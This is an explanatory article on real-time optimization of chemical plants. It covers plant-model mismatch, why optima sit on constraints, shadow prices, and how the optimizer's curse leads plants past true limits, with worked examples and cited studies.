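# How process optimizers exploit model error near plant constraints

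## How a plant is optimized and where the model can be wrong

Real-time optimization (RTO) repeatedly calculates the most profitable steady operating point of an industrial plant from a mathematical model of the plant and recent measurements. It developed in the chemical industry in the 1970s, when computers began to control plants online, and has since spread to food, paper and mineral processing (Marchetti, 2009, *Modifier-Adaptation Methodology for Real-Time Optimization*). Companies use it because a one per cent gain in yield at a high-capacity plant saves a significant amount of money over a year.

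RTO depends on its model more heavily than most uses of a model do. The optimizer searches the model for the best operating point and the plant then runs there, so an error in the equations can leave a real reactor running at the wrong point. Engineers call any difference between the model's predictions and the plant's behavior plant-model mismatch.

### A reactor and a distillation column

*Applications of Vinyl Acetate Monomer (VAM) Plant Model*, by Omata, Ootakara and colleagues, describes a detailed simulation of a plant that makes vinyl acetate, an ingredient of paints and adhesives. In the reactor, ethylene, oxygen and acetic acid react to form vinyl acetate and water, while a side reaction burns some of the ethylene to carbon dioxide and water. Both reactions release heat, which circulating boiler water removes by turning to steam. Only about 5 mol% of the gas leaving the reactor is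 vinyl acetate. Coolers condense the vinyl acetate, water and unreacted acetic acid, and a compressor returns most of the remaining gas to the reactor inlet. The liquid goes to a distillation column, where vinyl acetate and water leave at the top. Acetic acid leaves at the bottom and returns to the process.

Omata and colleagues list the limits within which the plant has to run, among them these:

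| Quantity | Limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen in the gas line | at most 8 mol% | explosion |
| Pressure in the gas line | at most 862 kPa (gauge) | mechanical strength |
| Peak reactor temperature | at least 130 °C | acetic acid would condense |
| Acetic acid in the product | at most 150 ppm | product specification |
| Vinyl acetate at the column bottom | at most 100 ppm | it would polymerize there |

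### The layers of control

Regulatory loops form the lowest layer. Each one holds a single measured quantity, such as a flow, temperature, pressure or level, at a target value called its setpoint, which is chosen outside the loop. In the vinyl acetate plant, one loop controls the oxygen concentration at the reactor, and another controls the column pressure by admitting nitrogen when the pressure is low and venting gas when it is high.

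The next layer considers many variables at once. *Understand Advanced Process Control*, an introduction from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), describes it as the layer that considers how each variable affects the performance of a whole process unit. Its usual tool is model predictive control (MPC), which uses a model to optimize a sequence of future moves, applies only the first, and repeats the optimization with new measurements. Industry adopted MPC because it handles large systems with many interacting variables and explicit limits. However, Skogestad (2023), in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, argues that combinations of simple elements (cascades, ratio controllers, selectors that switch between loops) can do much of what MPC does with far less information about the process.

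RTO sits above these and passes its result down as setpoints. Marchetti puts the time scale of process control at seconds to minutes and that of RTO at hours to days. Planning and scheduling, which set production targets and allocate raw materials, sit above RTO. Most RTO systems use a steady-state model, so they must wait for the plant to settle after each move before they can compare the model with measurements. The standard procedure, the two-step approach, alternates between refitting the model's parameters to the latest steady-state measurements and optimizing the refitted model.

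In a simplified version of the same process, described in *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima* (Dake, Bindlish and Rawlings, 2026), the optimizer sets five quantities: the feed rates of ethylene, oxygen and acetic acid, the fraction of the gas that is recycled to the reactor, and the reactor inlet temperature. Profit is the revenue from vinyl acetate minus the cost of feeds, recycling and treating the purge streams. Very high feed rates push material through the reactor too quickly to react, and very low ones make too little product. Recycling more gas improves the yield but uses more energy. At the best operating point, profit is 7.4% of revenue, which Dake and colleagues consider typical of commodity chemicals. Because the margin is so thin, a modest error in the operating point is expensive.

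### The plant problem and the model problem

*Modifier Adaptation for Real-Time Optimization* (Marchetti, François and colleagues, 2016) sets out the notation that most of the field uses. Let u stand for the decision variables, such as the five quantities above, and let yₚ(u) be the outputs (concentrations, temperatures, flows) that the plant settles to at u. A cost function φ converts inputs and outputs into money, with profit counted as negative because the convention is to minimize. The functions g express the limits, which are met when g is zero or less. The engineers know φ and g but not the map yₚ(u), so they use a model y(u) in its place.

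| | Plant | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Minimize over u | Φₚ(u) = φ(u, yₚ(u)) | Φ(u) = φ(u, y(u)) |
| Subject to | Gₚ(u) = g(u, yₚ(u)) ≤ 0 | G(u) = g(u, y(u)) ≤ 0 |
| Solution | uₚ⋆ | u⋆ |

The company wants the solution to the problem in the left column but can compute only the solution to the one in the right column. It learns the values of Φₚ and Gₚ one operating point at a time, by running the plant at each point.

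The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions describe what an optimum looks like. For the model problem there must exist numbers μᵢ, one for each limit, such that at u⋆

- Gᵢ ≤ 0 for every limit i,
- μᵢ ≥ 0 and μᵢGᵢ = 0 for every limit i,
- ∇Φ + Σᵢ μᵢ∇Gᵢ = 0.

The first line requires the point to respect all limits. The last line, a condition on the gradients, means that no small move can lower the cost without violating a limit. The number μᵢ is the Lagrange multiplier of limit i, the profit the plant would gain per unit of relaxation in that limit. By the middle line, only an active constraint, one that holds with equality at the optimum, can have a nonzero multiplier. If no limit is active, the conditions reduce to ∇Φ = 0, which means the profit surface is flat at the optimum.

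These first-order conditions hold at every local optimum where the gradients of the active constraints are linearly independent. But a point can satisfy them without being an optimum, so confirming an optimum also requires checking the curvature.

The plant's optimum satisfies the same conditions with Φₚ and Gₚ in place of Φ and G. Because these conditions depend on the slopes of the profit function, a model can misjudge profit by a constant amount everywhere and still lead to the right operating point. If its slopes are off, it can lead to the wrong point even when it predicts today's profit exactly. For the constraints, the model's values matter as well as its slopes.

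When the model gets the value of an active limit wrong, the plant misses that limit by exactly the model's error. Let δ(u) = Gₚ(u) − G(u) be the error in one limit. If the limit is active in the model, then G(u⋆) = 0, so Gₚ(u⋆) = δ(u⋆). Suppose the vinyl acetate model underestimates the acetic acid in the product by 20 ppm, and the cheapest operation runs right up to the 150 ppm specification. The optimizer then picks settings with a predicted 150 ppm, and the plant delivers 170. Had the model overestimated by 20 ppm, the plant would deliver 130, which is within specification but purer than customers pay for. Marchetti and colleagues call the direct application of model-based optima "quite hazardous" in this situation, where the optimum is close to a constraint whose value the model gets wrong.

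The calculation assumes that no controller below the RTO layer intervenes. If an analyser measures the acid continuously, such a controller can bring it back to 150 ppm without a model. The risk from model error is greatest when the limited quantity is not measured online or is measured only after a long delay.

### Where the mismatch comes from

Mismatch is parametric if better parameter values would remove it. Dake and colleagues produced a mild case in their control experiment. They gave the model the right form of rate law for both reactions and estimated nine parameters, including the concentration exponents, from simulated measurements. With noise-free data, the fit recovered the true values, and the profit loss at the resulting operating point was below 0.001%. With 1% sensor noise, two exponents whose true value is 1.1 were estimated as 1.02 and 1.01, and the loss rose to 1.28%. More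 or better data would reduce this error.

No choice of parameter values can remove structural mismatch, because the model's equations have the wrong form. In his thesis, Marchetti defines a model as structurally correct if some parameter values make its outputs and their first and second derivatives match the plant's at every permitted operating point. The standard example of structural mismatch is the Williams-Otto reactor, a textbook problem with three reactions. In the simulated plant, A and B form an intermediate C, which reacts with B to give the products P and E and with P to give a waste product G. The model omits C and uses two reactions, A + 2B → P + E and A + B + P → G. At the plant's optimum, C makes up only about 1.5% of the mass. Yet when Marchetti repeatedly refitted two rate constants by the two-step approach, the procedure settled at a reactor temperature of 84.0 °C, while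 the plant's optimum is at 89.7 °C.

Disturbances are changes in the plant or its surroundings after the model was built. Catalysts decay, heat exchangers foul, and the weather changes the temperature of the cooling water. In *Real-time optimization with online learning for pressure swing adsorption*, Rebello, Fontana and colleagues (2026) simulated an abrupt disturbance in a unit that separates methane from carbon dioxide. The unit's sorbent beds hold back carbon dioxide at high pressure and release it at low pressure. When the carbon dioxide fraction of the feed stepped from 0.40 to 0.50, the purity of the methane at the existing operating point fell from 92.3% to 76.9%. The optimizer's model had no input for feed composition, so its prediction did not change.

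The categories overlap, as Marchetti and colleagues point out. In the gas-separation case, the model lacked the disturbed variable, so the disturbance was also a structural error, which adjusting a few physical parameters could not represent. Rebello and colleagues instead retrained their model on 43 new samples taken near the current operating point. The optimizer then found a point that met the constraints, with a purity of 90.3%.

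### Learned models and learned controllers

The model in that study was a neural network, and such networks enter plant operation in two quite different ways.

One use of a neural network is as a surrogate model, a fast model that engineers fit to plant data or to a slower simulator and then place inside an ordinary optimizer. Surrogates are appealing largely because they are fast. Rebello and colleagues cite about 1500 core-hours for optimizing a single adsorption cycle with the detailed equations, which a network can cut to minutes. A network can also learn reaction kinetics from measurements, which is useful because the kinetics of industrial processes are seldom known from first principles. Dake and colleagues tried both a hybrid and a black-box model. The hybrid keeps the mass balances and the gas law and uses networks only for the unknown reaction rates, while the black-box model replaces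 the description of the reactor with a network that has to learn even the conservation of mass from data. Both kinds of surrogate have a validity domain, the region of operating conditions in which they have enough data to be trusted. The optimizer's equations don't include the boundary of that region unless an engineer adds it as a constraint.

The other way is as a policy, the rule a reinforcement-learning controller uses to turn measurements into control actions. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) formulates the task as a search for the policy that minimizes the expected sum of costs over time while keeping the state of the process within its limits with at least a stated probability. A training algorithm improves the policy by trial and error. This is costly and dangerous on a running reactor,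 so policies are usually trained in a simulator, sometimes followed by a shorter round of training on the plant. Policies have been used in several of the layers described above. Some tune regulatory loops, some choose setpoints in response to prices, and in one hierarchical design a policy sets the schedule for an MPC layer that enforces the constraints.

With a surrogate, the optimizer searches the model each time conditions change, and an engineer can inspect the predicted optimum before anyone applies it. With a policy, the search happens only during training, so by the time the policy operates, the simulator's errors are part of the network's weights. Training over a range of simulator parameters gives some protection against parametric mismatch. It does less for structural mismatch because, as Bloor and colleagues note, random parameters describe uncertainty within a known model structure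 and do not establish whether that structure represents the plant.

### The claim

A common suspicion is that all these methods move the plant to operating points where the model underestimates cost or risk. This suspicion combines two separate mechanisms.

Even with a perfect model, an optimizer would push a plant toward its limits, because profit often keeps rising until the plant reaches a constraint. For example, the control system in the American patent *Control of a vinyl acetate process* raises the oxygen concentration and reactor pressure as far as safety allows. Both improve selectivity, the share of the raw material that becomes product rather than carbon dioxide.

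An optimizer ranks candidate points by predicted profit, so it tends to favor points whose profit the model overstates, and the point it chooses tends to earn less than predicted. This can happen even away from any constraint. In the benchmark of Dake and colleagues, the true optimum is in the interior of the permitted range, with no constraint active, and most of their neural-network models still placed it badly. That result alone does not prove that the optimizer favored optimistic errors, since wrong slopes can misplace an optimum in any direction.

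When a constraint is active, an optimistic error of size δ in the modeled limit appears in the model as extra room to operate. A positive multiplier means that using this room raises predicted profit, so the optimizer uses all of it and the plant exceeds the true limit by δ. A pessimistic error of the same size only loses potential profit. How exposed a plant is to this danger depends first on whether its most profitable point lies on a limit.

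## Why the most profitable operating point lies on a constraint

The most profitable operating point of a chemical process usually lies on at least one limit, though often on fewer limits than you would expect from the simplest argument, which starts from linear problems.

### Linear profit, throughput and purity

If profit and every limit are linear in the decision variables, the problem is a linear program. The gradient ∇Φ then has the same nonzero value everywhere, so the condition ∇Φ + Σᵢ μᵢ∇Gᵢ = 0 can hold only if some multiplier is positive, which requires an active limit.

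With n decision variables and fewer than n active limits, the plant can still move in some direction while staying on all the active limits. Profit changes at a constant rate along that direction, so moving one way or the other raises it or leaves it unchanged until the plant meets another limit. If the permitted region is bounded, repeating this step leads to a vertex, a point where n limits are active at once.

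Many real processes are nearly linear. Skogestad (2000), in *Plantwide control*, cites a 1970 study of distillation columns by Maarleveld and Rijnsdorp for the rule that, if the process model is not too nonlinear, the optimum lies at the intersection of as many constraints as there are degrees of freedom. Degrees of freedom are the quantities that operators can set independently at steady state. Arkun and Stephanopoulos later worked on how a control system can track such constraints.

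Throughput is one reason for the near-linearity. De Araújo, Govatsmark and Skogestad (2007), in *Application of plantwide control to the HDA process*, optimized a simulated process that makes benzene from toluene and hydrogen. In their calculation, a pound-mole (454 moles) of toluene costs $6.04, a pound-mole of benzene sells for $9.04, and each toluene molecule in the main reaction yields one benzene molecule. The best annual profit was $4.55 million with toluene feed capped at 285 pound-moles per hour, $4.69 million with a cap of 300, and $4.90 million with a cap of 315. Extra feed stayed profitable over this range, so the optimum was at the cap in all three cases.

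Product purity reaches its limit for a different reason. Jacobsen and Skogestad, in *Active Constraint Regions for Optimal Operation of Distillation Columns*, simulated a column that separates an equal mixture of two components, A and B. The top product must be at least 95% A and sells for $2 per mole. The bottom product must be at least 99% B and sells for $1. Each mole of B that leaves in the top product earns an extra dollar, and removing it would take more energy. The most profitable top product is therefore exactly 95% A at any feed rate and energy price at which the column can meet its limits. Engineers call this the "avoid product giveaway" rule. The rule does not extend to the cheaper product. When energy is cheap, it is most profitable to purify the bottom product beyond its specification, to about 99.2% B, because the A recovered from it sells for twice as much in the top product.

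### A plant with one decision variable

A plant with a single decision variable u, such as a feed rate in arbitrary units, can show how an active limit changes the profit lost to a mistake. Its yield is worth 6u − u², where the second term represents poorer conversion at high feed. Running costs are u², so profit is 6u − 2u². Without a limit, profit peaks at 4.5 when u = 1.5, where the slope 6 − 4u is zero.

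If we add a safety limit, u ≤ 1, profit is still rising when the plant reaches it, so the optimum is at u = 1, with a profit of 4. In the notation of the KKT conditions, Φ = −(6u − 2u²) and G = u − 1, so the gradient condition is −6 + 4u + μ = 0 and the multiplier at u = 1 is 2. If the limit moved out to 1.1, profit would rise to 4.18. The gain of 0.18 is close to 0.2, the multiplier times the change in the limit (2 × 0.1), and the approximation improves for smaller changes. Economists call the multiplier a shadow price.

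If the plant's best operating point is an interior optimum, running a distance m from it in either direction causes a loss of 2m². If the best point is on the limit, running m short of it causes a loss of 2m + 2m².

| Distance m | Loss at the interior optimum | Loss short of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.105 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.0202 |

The same pattern holds in general. At an interior optimum the slope of the cost is zero, so the first term of a Taylor expansion vanishes and the loss is approximately ½(u − u⋆)ᵀH(u − u⋆), where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the cost. Engineers call this a second-order loss. At an active constraint the slope is not zero, so the loss is first-order. *Active Constraint Regions for Optimal Operation of Chemical Processes* (Jacobsen and Skogestad, 2011) gives the loss from operating a small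 distance Δc inside a limit as λ|Δc|, where λ is the multiplier, written μ above.

A margin of 0.1 therefore costs the small plant 5.5% of its profit, while missing the interior optimum by the same amount costs 0.4%. This is why an optimizer pushes the plant up to a limit, and why engineers are reluctant to keep a margin.

Overshooting also affects profit differently in the two cases. Overshooting the interior optimum by 0.1 lowers profit by 0.02, just as undershooting does. Overshooting the limit by 0.1 raises profit to 4.18. The profit function has no term for the accident that the limit exists to prevent, so only the constraint keeps the optimizer from exceeding the limit.

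The comparison depends on how sharply profit curves at the interior optimum. If the curvature were eleven times as great, missing the interior optimum by 0.1 would also reduce profit by 0.22. For this reason, Skogestad considers sharp interior optima the hard case for control and constrained optima an easy one, since an action such as keeping a valve closed is simple. But if no instrument measures the limited quantity online, the plant needs a margin from the limit, and each unit of margin reduces profit by the constraint's multiplier.

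### The price of each limit in a benzene process

The benzene process has 13 degrees of freedom. De Araújo and colleagues found six active constraints at the optimum, and the same six stayed active when they changed the feed and the constraint limits. One is the minimum separator temperature of 95 °F, which helps the process recycle hydrogen. The researchers changed the limits on the other five one at a time, optimizing the process again after each change. Annual profit before these changes was $4,693,400, at prices published in 1988.

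| Active limit | Changed to | Change in annual profit |
|---|---|---|
| Toluene feed at most 300 lbmol/h | 315 | +$209,800 (+4.5%) |
| Hydrogen-to-aromatics ratio at least 5 | 5.5 | −$107,800 (−2.3%) |
| Quencher outlet at most 1150 °F | 1170 | +$29,100 (+0.6%) |
| Benzene purity at least 99.97% | 99.60% | +$12,100 (+0.3%) |
| Reactor pressure at most 500 psi | 520 | −$28,700 (−0.6%) |

The hydrogen ratio has a minimum because too little hydrogen lets coke (solid carbon) form in the reactor. Raising that minimum by a tenth costs 2.3% of profit, so an unnecessary margin there is expensive. Benzene purity is also an active constraint, but allowing thirteen times as much impurity raises profit by only 0.3%, because the columns have many stages and high purity takes little extra energy. A margin on an active constraint can therefore cost almost nothing if the constraint's multiplier is small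 enough.

The pressure result does not fit the theory. Raising an upper limit can never lower the best attainable profit, because the old operating point is still allowed. Either the calculation fixed the pressure at 520 psi instead of allowing any pressure up to 520, or the numerical search stopped short of the optimum. In the first case, the best pressure is below 520 psi, and raising the limit may add very little profit.

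De Araújo and colleagues also compared their optimum with an operating point that Luyben published in 2002 for the same process. Luyben's point was about 16% less profitable. They attributed the difference to Luyben fixing the compressor power in advance and not holding the hydrogen ratio at its minimum.

### Optima away from the limits

Seven of the 13 degrees of freedom in the benzene process are not at a limit, so the optimum is far from a vertex. Five of the seven are product compositions in the distillation columns, where purer streams recover more material but take more energy to produce. De Araújo and colleagues raised the impurity levels by factors of 1.5 to 5, and profit hardly changed. The second-order formula predicts such small losses near a flat optimum.

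Selectivity can also keep a variable away from its limit. In their 2011 study of chemical processes, Jacobsen and Skogestad simulated a reactor that converts A to a product B, with a side reaction that turns A into a by-product C. A column separates the products, and part of its top stream returns to the reactor. Heat speeds up both reactions, but it speeds up the side reaction more. At most feed rates the plant needs the extra conversion, so the best reactor temperature is its maximum, 390 K. At a feed of 0.1 mol/s, almost all of the A reacts anyway, and the best temperature drops to 328.8 K because a cooler reactor wastes less A. Jacobsen and Skogestad raised the maximum from 355 K to make this effect visible, since it occurred only in a very small range with the original value. The range was much larger in a related process described by Jagtap and colleagues, where temperature had a stronger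 effect.

The recycle stream involves a similar trade-off. Returning more unreacted A to the reactor makes more product, but the column has to boil more liquid. At intermediate feed rates, the best recycle flow is between its limits. At very low feed rates it is zero, because the stream would carry little A and mostly by-product. It is also zero when energy is expensive enough, at about $0.10 per mole of vapor in the column.

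Even throughput can have an interior optimum. As the feed to the simulated plant increases, a smaller share of it reacts, and at some point the extra product no longer pays for the extra feed. Jacobsen and Skogestad call this point the economic bottleneck. It occurs at a lower feed rate than the physical bottleneck, beyond which the plant cannot meet its purity specification. A plant that has to process whatever an upstream unit sends can therefore run above its most profitable feed rate.

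The giveaway rule also has exceptions, because it assumes that buyers pay the same price for any product within specification and that extra purity takes more energy. In a second version of their distillation column, Jacobsen and Skogestad assumed that buyers pay only for the A in the top product. With a feed of 0.7 mol/s and cheap energy, the best operating point then had no active constraint. Both products were about 99% pure, and the vapor flow was well below its maximum. Dake and colleagues also found an interior optimum for vinyl acetate after setting the minimum production rate to zero.

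| Simulated process | Degrees of freedom | Active limits at the optimum | Limits active in every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benzene from toluene | 13 | 6 | the same six |
| Reactor, column and recycle | 5 | 3 to 5 | product purity, reactor contents |
| One column, fixed prices | 2 | 1 or 2 | purity of the valuable product |
| One column, price depends on purity | 2 | 0 to 2 | none |
| Two columns in series | 4 | 1 to 4 | purity of the most valuable product |

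All five processes are simulations from one research group in Trondheim, and Jacobsen and Skogestad describe the recycle process as a "toy example". These examples support the claim that at least one limit is active at the optimum, except when prices depend on purity. They support the stronger claim, that the optimum lies at a vertex, only under some conditions, mostly at high feed rates or high energy prices.

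### Limits that become active as prices change

In the one-variable plant, suppose energy becomes more expensive, so that running costs are cu² instead of u². Without the limit, the optimum would be at u = 3/(1 + c). When c is below 2, this is above 1, so the limit is active and its multiplier is 4 − 2c. The multiplier falls from its original value of 2 at c = 1 to zero at c = 2. At c = 3, the best operating point is u = 0.75, and a small error in the position of the limit no longer matters.

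The same thing happens in the distillation column with fixed prices. When energy costs $0.01 per mole of vapor, only the purity limit of the top product is active at low feed. Above a feed of 1.233 mol/s, the maximum vapor flow becomes active too. When energy costs more than about $0.0144 per mole, the optimum no longer over-purifies the bottom product, so its purity limit becomes active. Jacobsen and Skogestad note that energy prices can change greatly from one day to the next, so the same column may run against its vapor limit one day and a purity limit the next. Their *Active constraint regions for optimal operation of a simple LNG process* (2011) maps the active limits in natural gas liquefaction against feed rate and ambient temperature.

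When a limit first becomes active, relaxing it adds little profit. In the distillation column, the multiplier of the vapor limit is zero at a feed of 1.233 mol/s and grows very slowly up to about 1.37 mol/s. Over that range, operators can keep a margin from the vapor limit with almost no loss of profit. The column can handle at most 1.435 mol/s, so extra vapor capacity becomes valuable only when the feed is close to that maximum.

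## The optimizer's curse in plant decisions

The optimizer's curse is an optimizer's tendency to favor points whose value its model overestimates, even if the model is right on average. The name comes from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), an article on decision analysis, the practice of ranking options by their estimated value.

### Why the best estimate disappoints

Suppose a company has n options with true values v₁, …, vₙ and noisy estimates V₁, …, Vₙ. The estimates are unbiased, meaning that Vᵢ would average vᵢ if the estimate were repeated many times. Smith and Winkler proved that if the company picks the option with the highest estimate, the average true value of the chosen option is at most its average estimate, and usually less.

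The proof is short enough for Ben-Haim (2019) to give it in a few lines of his *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. Call the chosen option c and the truly best option b. Then

V_c − v_c ≥ V_c − v_b ≥ V_b − v_b.

The left inequality holds because b is the best option, so v_b is at least v_c. The right one holds because c has the highest estimate, so V_c is at least V_b. Since the estimates are unbiased, the last expression averages zero, so V_c − v_c averages zero or more. This average is positive if there is any chance that another option's estimate exceeds b's. The errors need not be independent or normally distributed.

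Smith and Winkler's first example has three options, each worth exactly zero, whose estimated values have independent, normally distributed errors. The highest of the three estimates is on average 0.85 standard deviations above zero, so a company that chooses that option should expect a disappointment of that size. With ten options, the expected disappointment is 1.54 standard deviations.

Disappointment is greatest when the options have equal true values. If the true values differ by much more than the errors, the best option nearly always has the highest estimate, and its estimate is unbiased. Because of a simulation error, the 2006 article overstated how quickly disappointment shrinks as the true values spread apart. According to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart still give a disappointment of 0.54 standard deviations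 (the article had 0.22), and the company picks the best one 73% of the time. The disappointment falls to 0.21 at a spacing of two standard deviations and 0.07 at three.

The argument also applies to RTO, which chooses from a continuous range of operating points rather than a list of options. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the optimizer's curse from Jensen's inequality for decisions that minimize a cost estimated from data. For any data set, the lowest estimated cost is no higher than the estimated cost of the truly best decision. Averaged over data sets, the lowest estimated cost is therefore no higher than the true cost of the best decision. That true cost is in turn no higher than the true cost of the decision the optimizer picked.

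### Five feed arrangements with the same limit

In these examples the three options are equally good, so the company loses nothing by choosing among them. The only harm is a forecast that turns out too high. Gelman (2026), in a blog post also called *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the optimizer is not making bad decisions, but that a naive estimate of their value is too optimistic. Errors in a constraint have a different effect, because the plant runs at the constraint's estimated value.

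Suppose a plant can feed its reactor in five ways, using different combinations of inlets and preheaters. In each arrangement, the reactor overheats above 100 tonnes per hour. The engineers don't know this, so they estimate each limit separately, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 2 tonnes per hour. Profit rises with the feed rate, so they plan to run at the estimated limit.

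If only one arrangement is available, a plant running at the estimated limit exceeds the true limit whenever the error is positive, which is half the time. With all five available, the optimizer picks the one with the highest estimated limit. The plant then stays within the true limit only if all five errors are negative, which has a probability of (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. It exceeds the limit in the other 97% of cases. The average excess is 1.163 standard deviations, or 2.33 tonnes per hour.

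| Arrangements compared | Average excess over the true limit (t/h) | Cases in which the plant exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.13 | 75% |
| 3 | 1.69 | 88% |
| 5 | 2.33 | 97% |
| 10 | 3.08 | 99.9% |

Adding options did not make any of the five estimates less accurate. The engineers would see the problem only by comparing the selected arrangement's estimate with its measured limit. Any margin has to be sized for that arrangement, not for an arbitrary one.

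*Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) reports the same dependence on the number of candidates in a different problem, choosing sequences of interventions within a cost budget. A rule that treated the cost estimates as exact exceeded the budget in 4.6% of cases when choosing among seven strategies and in 8.0% when choosing among 21. These rates are far lower than those in the table, where every option is right at its limit and all are equally good.

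### Correlated errors

The five errors were independent, which is unrealistic for a plant. All five arrangements feed the same reactor, so if the model underestimates the heat of reaction, it overestimates all five limits.

Smith and Winkler illustrate the effect with two options of equal value, where each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the decision maker picks it. If the errors always agree, the chosen estimate is too high 50% of the time, and the average disappointment is zero. Negatively correlated errors make the curse worse.

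Suppose that the errors for any two feed arrangements have a correlation of 0.5. Half of the variance then comes from an error that all five share, which raises or lowers every estimate equally and so cannot change which arrangement the optimizer picks. Only the other half affects the choice, so the average excess falls from 2.33 to 1.64 tonnes per hour. The plant exceeds the limit in five cases out of six.

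Correlation also keeps the curse finite when an optimizer searches a continuous range. Two neighboring reactor temperatures have nearly the same model error, so a thousand closely spaced points may behave like a handful of independent ones. The shared error remains, however, so even if the errors are perfectly correlated, the plant is over its limit half the time, as it is with one arrangement.

### Does the optimizer go where the model is most wrong?

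People often make the stronger claim that an optimizer finds the places where its model is most wrong. An early version comes from finance, where Michaud (1989) wrote in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma* that the standard method for choosing investments from estimated returns and risks tends to maximize the effects of errors in those estimates. Kritzman dismissed this as hype in a 2006 article, and Michaud replied in a 2019 comment. *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) states that when constraints are learned from data, optimization can systematically exploit small errors and return points that break the true limits.

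The strong claim needs four premises:

1. The model's error varies from one operating point to another.
2. The optimizer favors points where the error is optimistic.
3. Among those points, it ends up where the error is largest.
4. Errors are larger near the limits, where profit pushes the plant.

An error that is the same for every arrangement does not change their ranking, so it does not affect which one is chosen. But a model fitted to a finite amount of noisy data always has some error that varies between arrangements. A better model reduces this problem but does not remove it. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines four common reasons for trusting a model's estimate of what a decision will achieve: the model is accurate and well calibrated, the data come from randomized assignment, the model has the right form,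 and the analysts split their data. It finds that large spurious benefits can appear even when all four hold. For plants, this means that parametric error is enough to cause the curse, even when the model's structure is correct.

**Preference for optimism.** The theorem shows that, when estimates are unbiased, optimization favors optimistic errors on average. It has little bearing on a single decision made with one plant model, whose error at each point is fixed. A structurally wrong model can be pessimistic around the predicted optimum. If the model is biased toward optimism, that bias adds to the effect of selection.

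An optimizer ranks points by true value plus error, so the point it picks does not always have the largest error. Suppose three arrangements have true limits of 100, 100 and 106, and the errors in their estimates are −5, +3 and +1. The estimates are then 95, 103 and 107, and the optimizer picks the third arrangement, even though its error is the smallest in magnitude. The error of −5 is the largest in magnitude, and it gives the first arrangement the lowest estimate.

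*Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (Thind, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which prices alone determine whether the optimizer picks a point where the model error is large or zero. Two decision variables, u and v, each range from 0 to 1. The true limit is u + v ≤ 1, but the model leaves out u and requires only v ≤ 1, so its error equals u. A margin of 0.9 covers the error at 90% of randomly chosen points, whatever the prices, and tightens the model's limit to v ≤ 0.1. Profit rises with v, so the optimizer always sets v to 0.1. If profit also rises with u, the optimizer sets u to 1, where the error is largest, and the total of 1.1 breaks the true limit. If profit falls with u, it sets u to 0, where the error is zero.

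**Errors near the limits.** A model's errors are likely to be larger near a limit if operators have always kept well away from it, because the model has to extrapolate there. The effect on selection can be large. Suppose two arrangements both have a true limit of 100, and the model's error has a standard deviation of 1 for the familiar arrangement and 4 for the unfamiliar one. If the optimizer picks the higher estimate, it will choose each arrangement half the time. The chosen estimate will be too high by an average of 0.19 when it picks the familiar arrangement and 3.10 when it picks the unfamiliar one.

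*WingBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents search for better aircraft wings, describes how the surrogate's error varies most away from its training data, which is where optimization pushes the search. The power-electronics study *Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design of Insulated-Gate Bipolar Transistor Power Modules* (2026) measured this effect for a surrogate trained on 48 designs to predict mechanical stress. Its largest errors in ceramic stress were at the edges of the design space, and it underestimated stress most, by about a quarter, for the designs that the optimizers selected for low stress. Two rounds of adding detailed simulations at the selected designs removed most of the error at the best compromise designs. The study calls the finding indicative, partly because the simulated stress itself changed by up to about 16% with the fineness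 of the computational grid.

When a plant has run against the same limit for years, most of its data come from close to that limit, so the model may be most accurate there.

### A test on learned constraints

Thind and colleagues also tested whether selection itself causes the trouble or learned models are simply inaccurate near a limit. They used a simulated methane reactor that must make a minimum amount of benzene, a version of the Williams-Otto plant with a minimum product flow, and a model of the Hanoi water network with a minimum pressure at every junction. In each case, they replaced the constraint with a surrogate and solved the problem for 200 objectives in each of five runs.

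They added a margin by split conformal prediction, which measures the surrogate's errors at randomly chosen points not used for training, then sets the margin so that about 90% of the errors fall below it. The margin worked as intended on new random points, covering 89% to 94% of them, but it hardly helped at the points the optimizer chose.

| Simulated system | Violations without the margin | Violations with the margin |
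|---|---|---|
| Methane reactor | 48.8% | 48.5% |
| Williams-Otto plant | 36.6% | 35.2% |
| Hanoi water network | 50.7% | 48.5% |

The first column looks like the even odds of a single feed arrangement, but the researchers deliberately fitted the surrogates to overstate the constraint at most training points. That may also be why the margin made so little difference, since the surrogates already covered most random points without it.

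A second experiment, on the reactor and the Williams-Otto plant, compared the optimizer's chosen points with random points equally close to the model's boundary. In 26 of 30 runs the margin covered fewer than 90% of the chosen points, and in the worst run it covered 17%. In almost every run it covered a larger share of the random points, by 12 to 70 percentage points, so being near the boundary does not explain the whole loss of coverage. Adding a penalty that pulled the optimizer toward a safe interior point raised coverage to 100% in 28 of the 30 runs.

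This is good evidence that selection finds optimistic errors and that accuracy at random points does not guard against them, but it does not support the stronger claim that the optimizer found the largest errors. All three systems are simulations with five to eight decision variables, and the objectives came from distributions the researchers chose.

### Shrinking estimates toward a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with a prior, a probability distribution for the true value before the estimate was made. If the prior is normal with mean m and standard deviation τ, and the estimate V has an error of standard deviation σ, Bayes' rule gives the corrected estimate

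m + w(V − m), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

The weight w is the share of the variation between estimates that comes from real differences. Suppose experience with similar reactors suggests feed limits of around 100 tonnes per hour, with a standard deviation of 2. The errors in the estimates also have a standard deviation of 2, so w is 0.5. If the best-looking arrangement has an estimated limit of 104, its corrected limit is 102.

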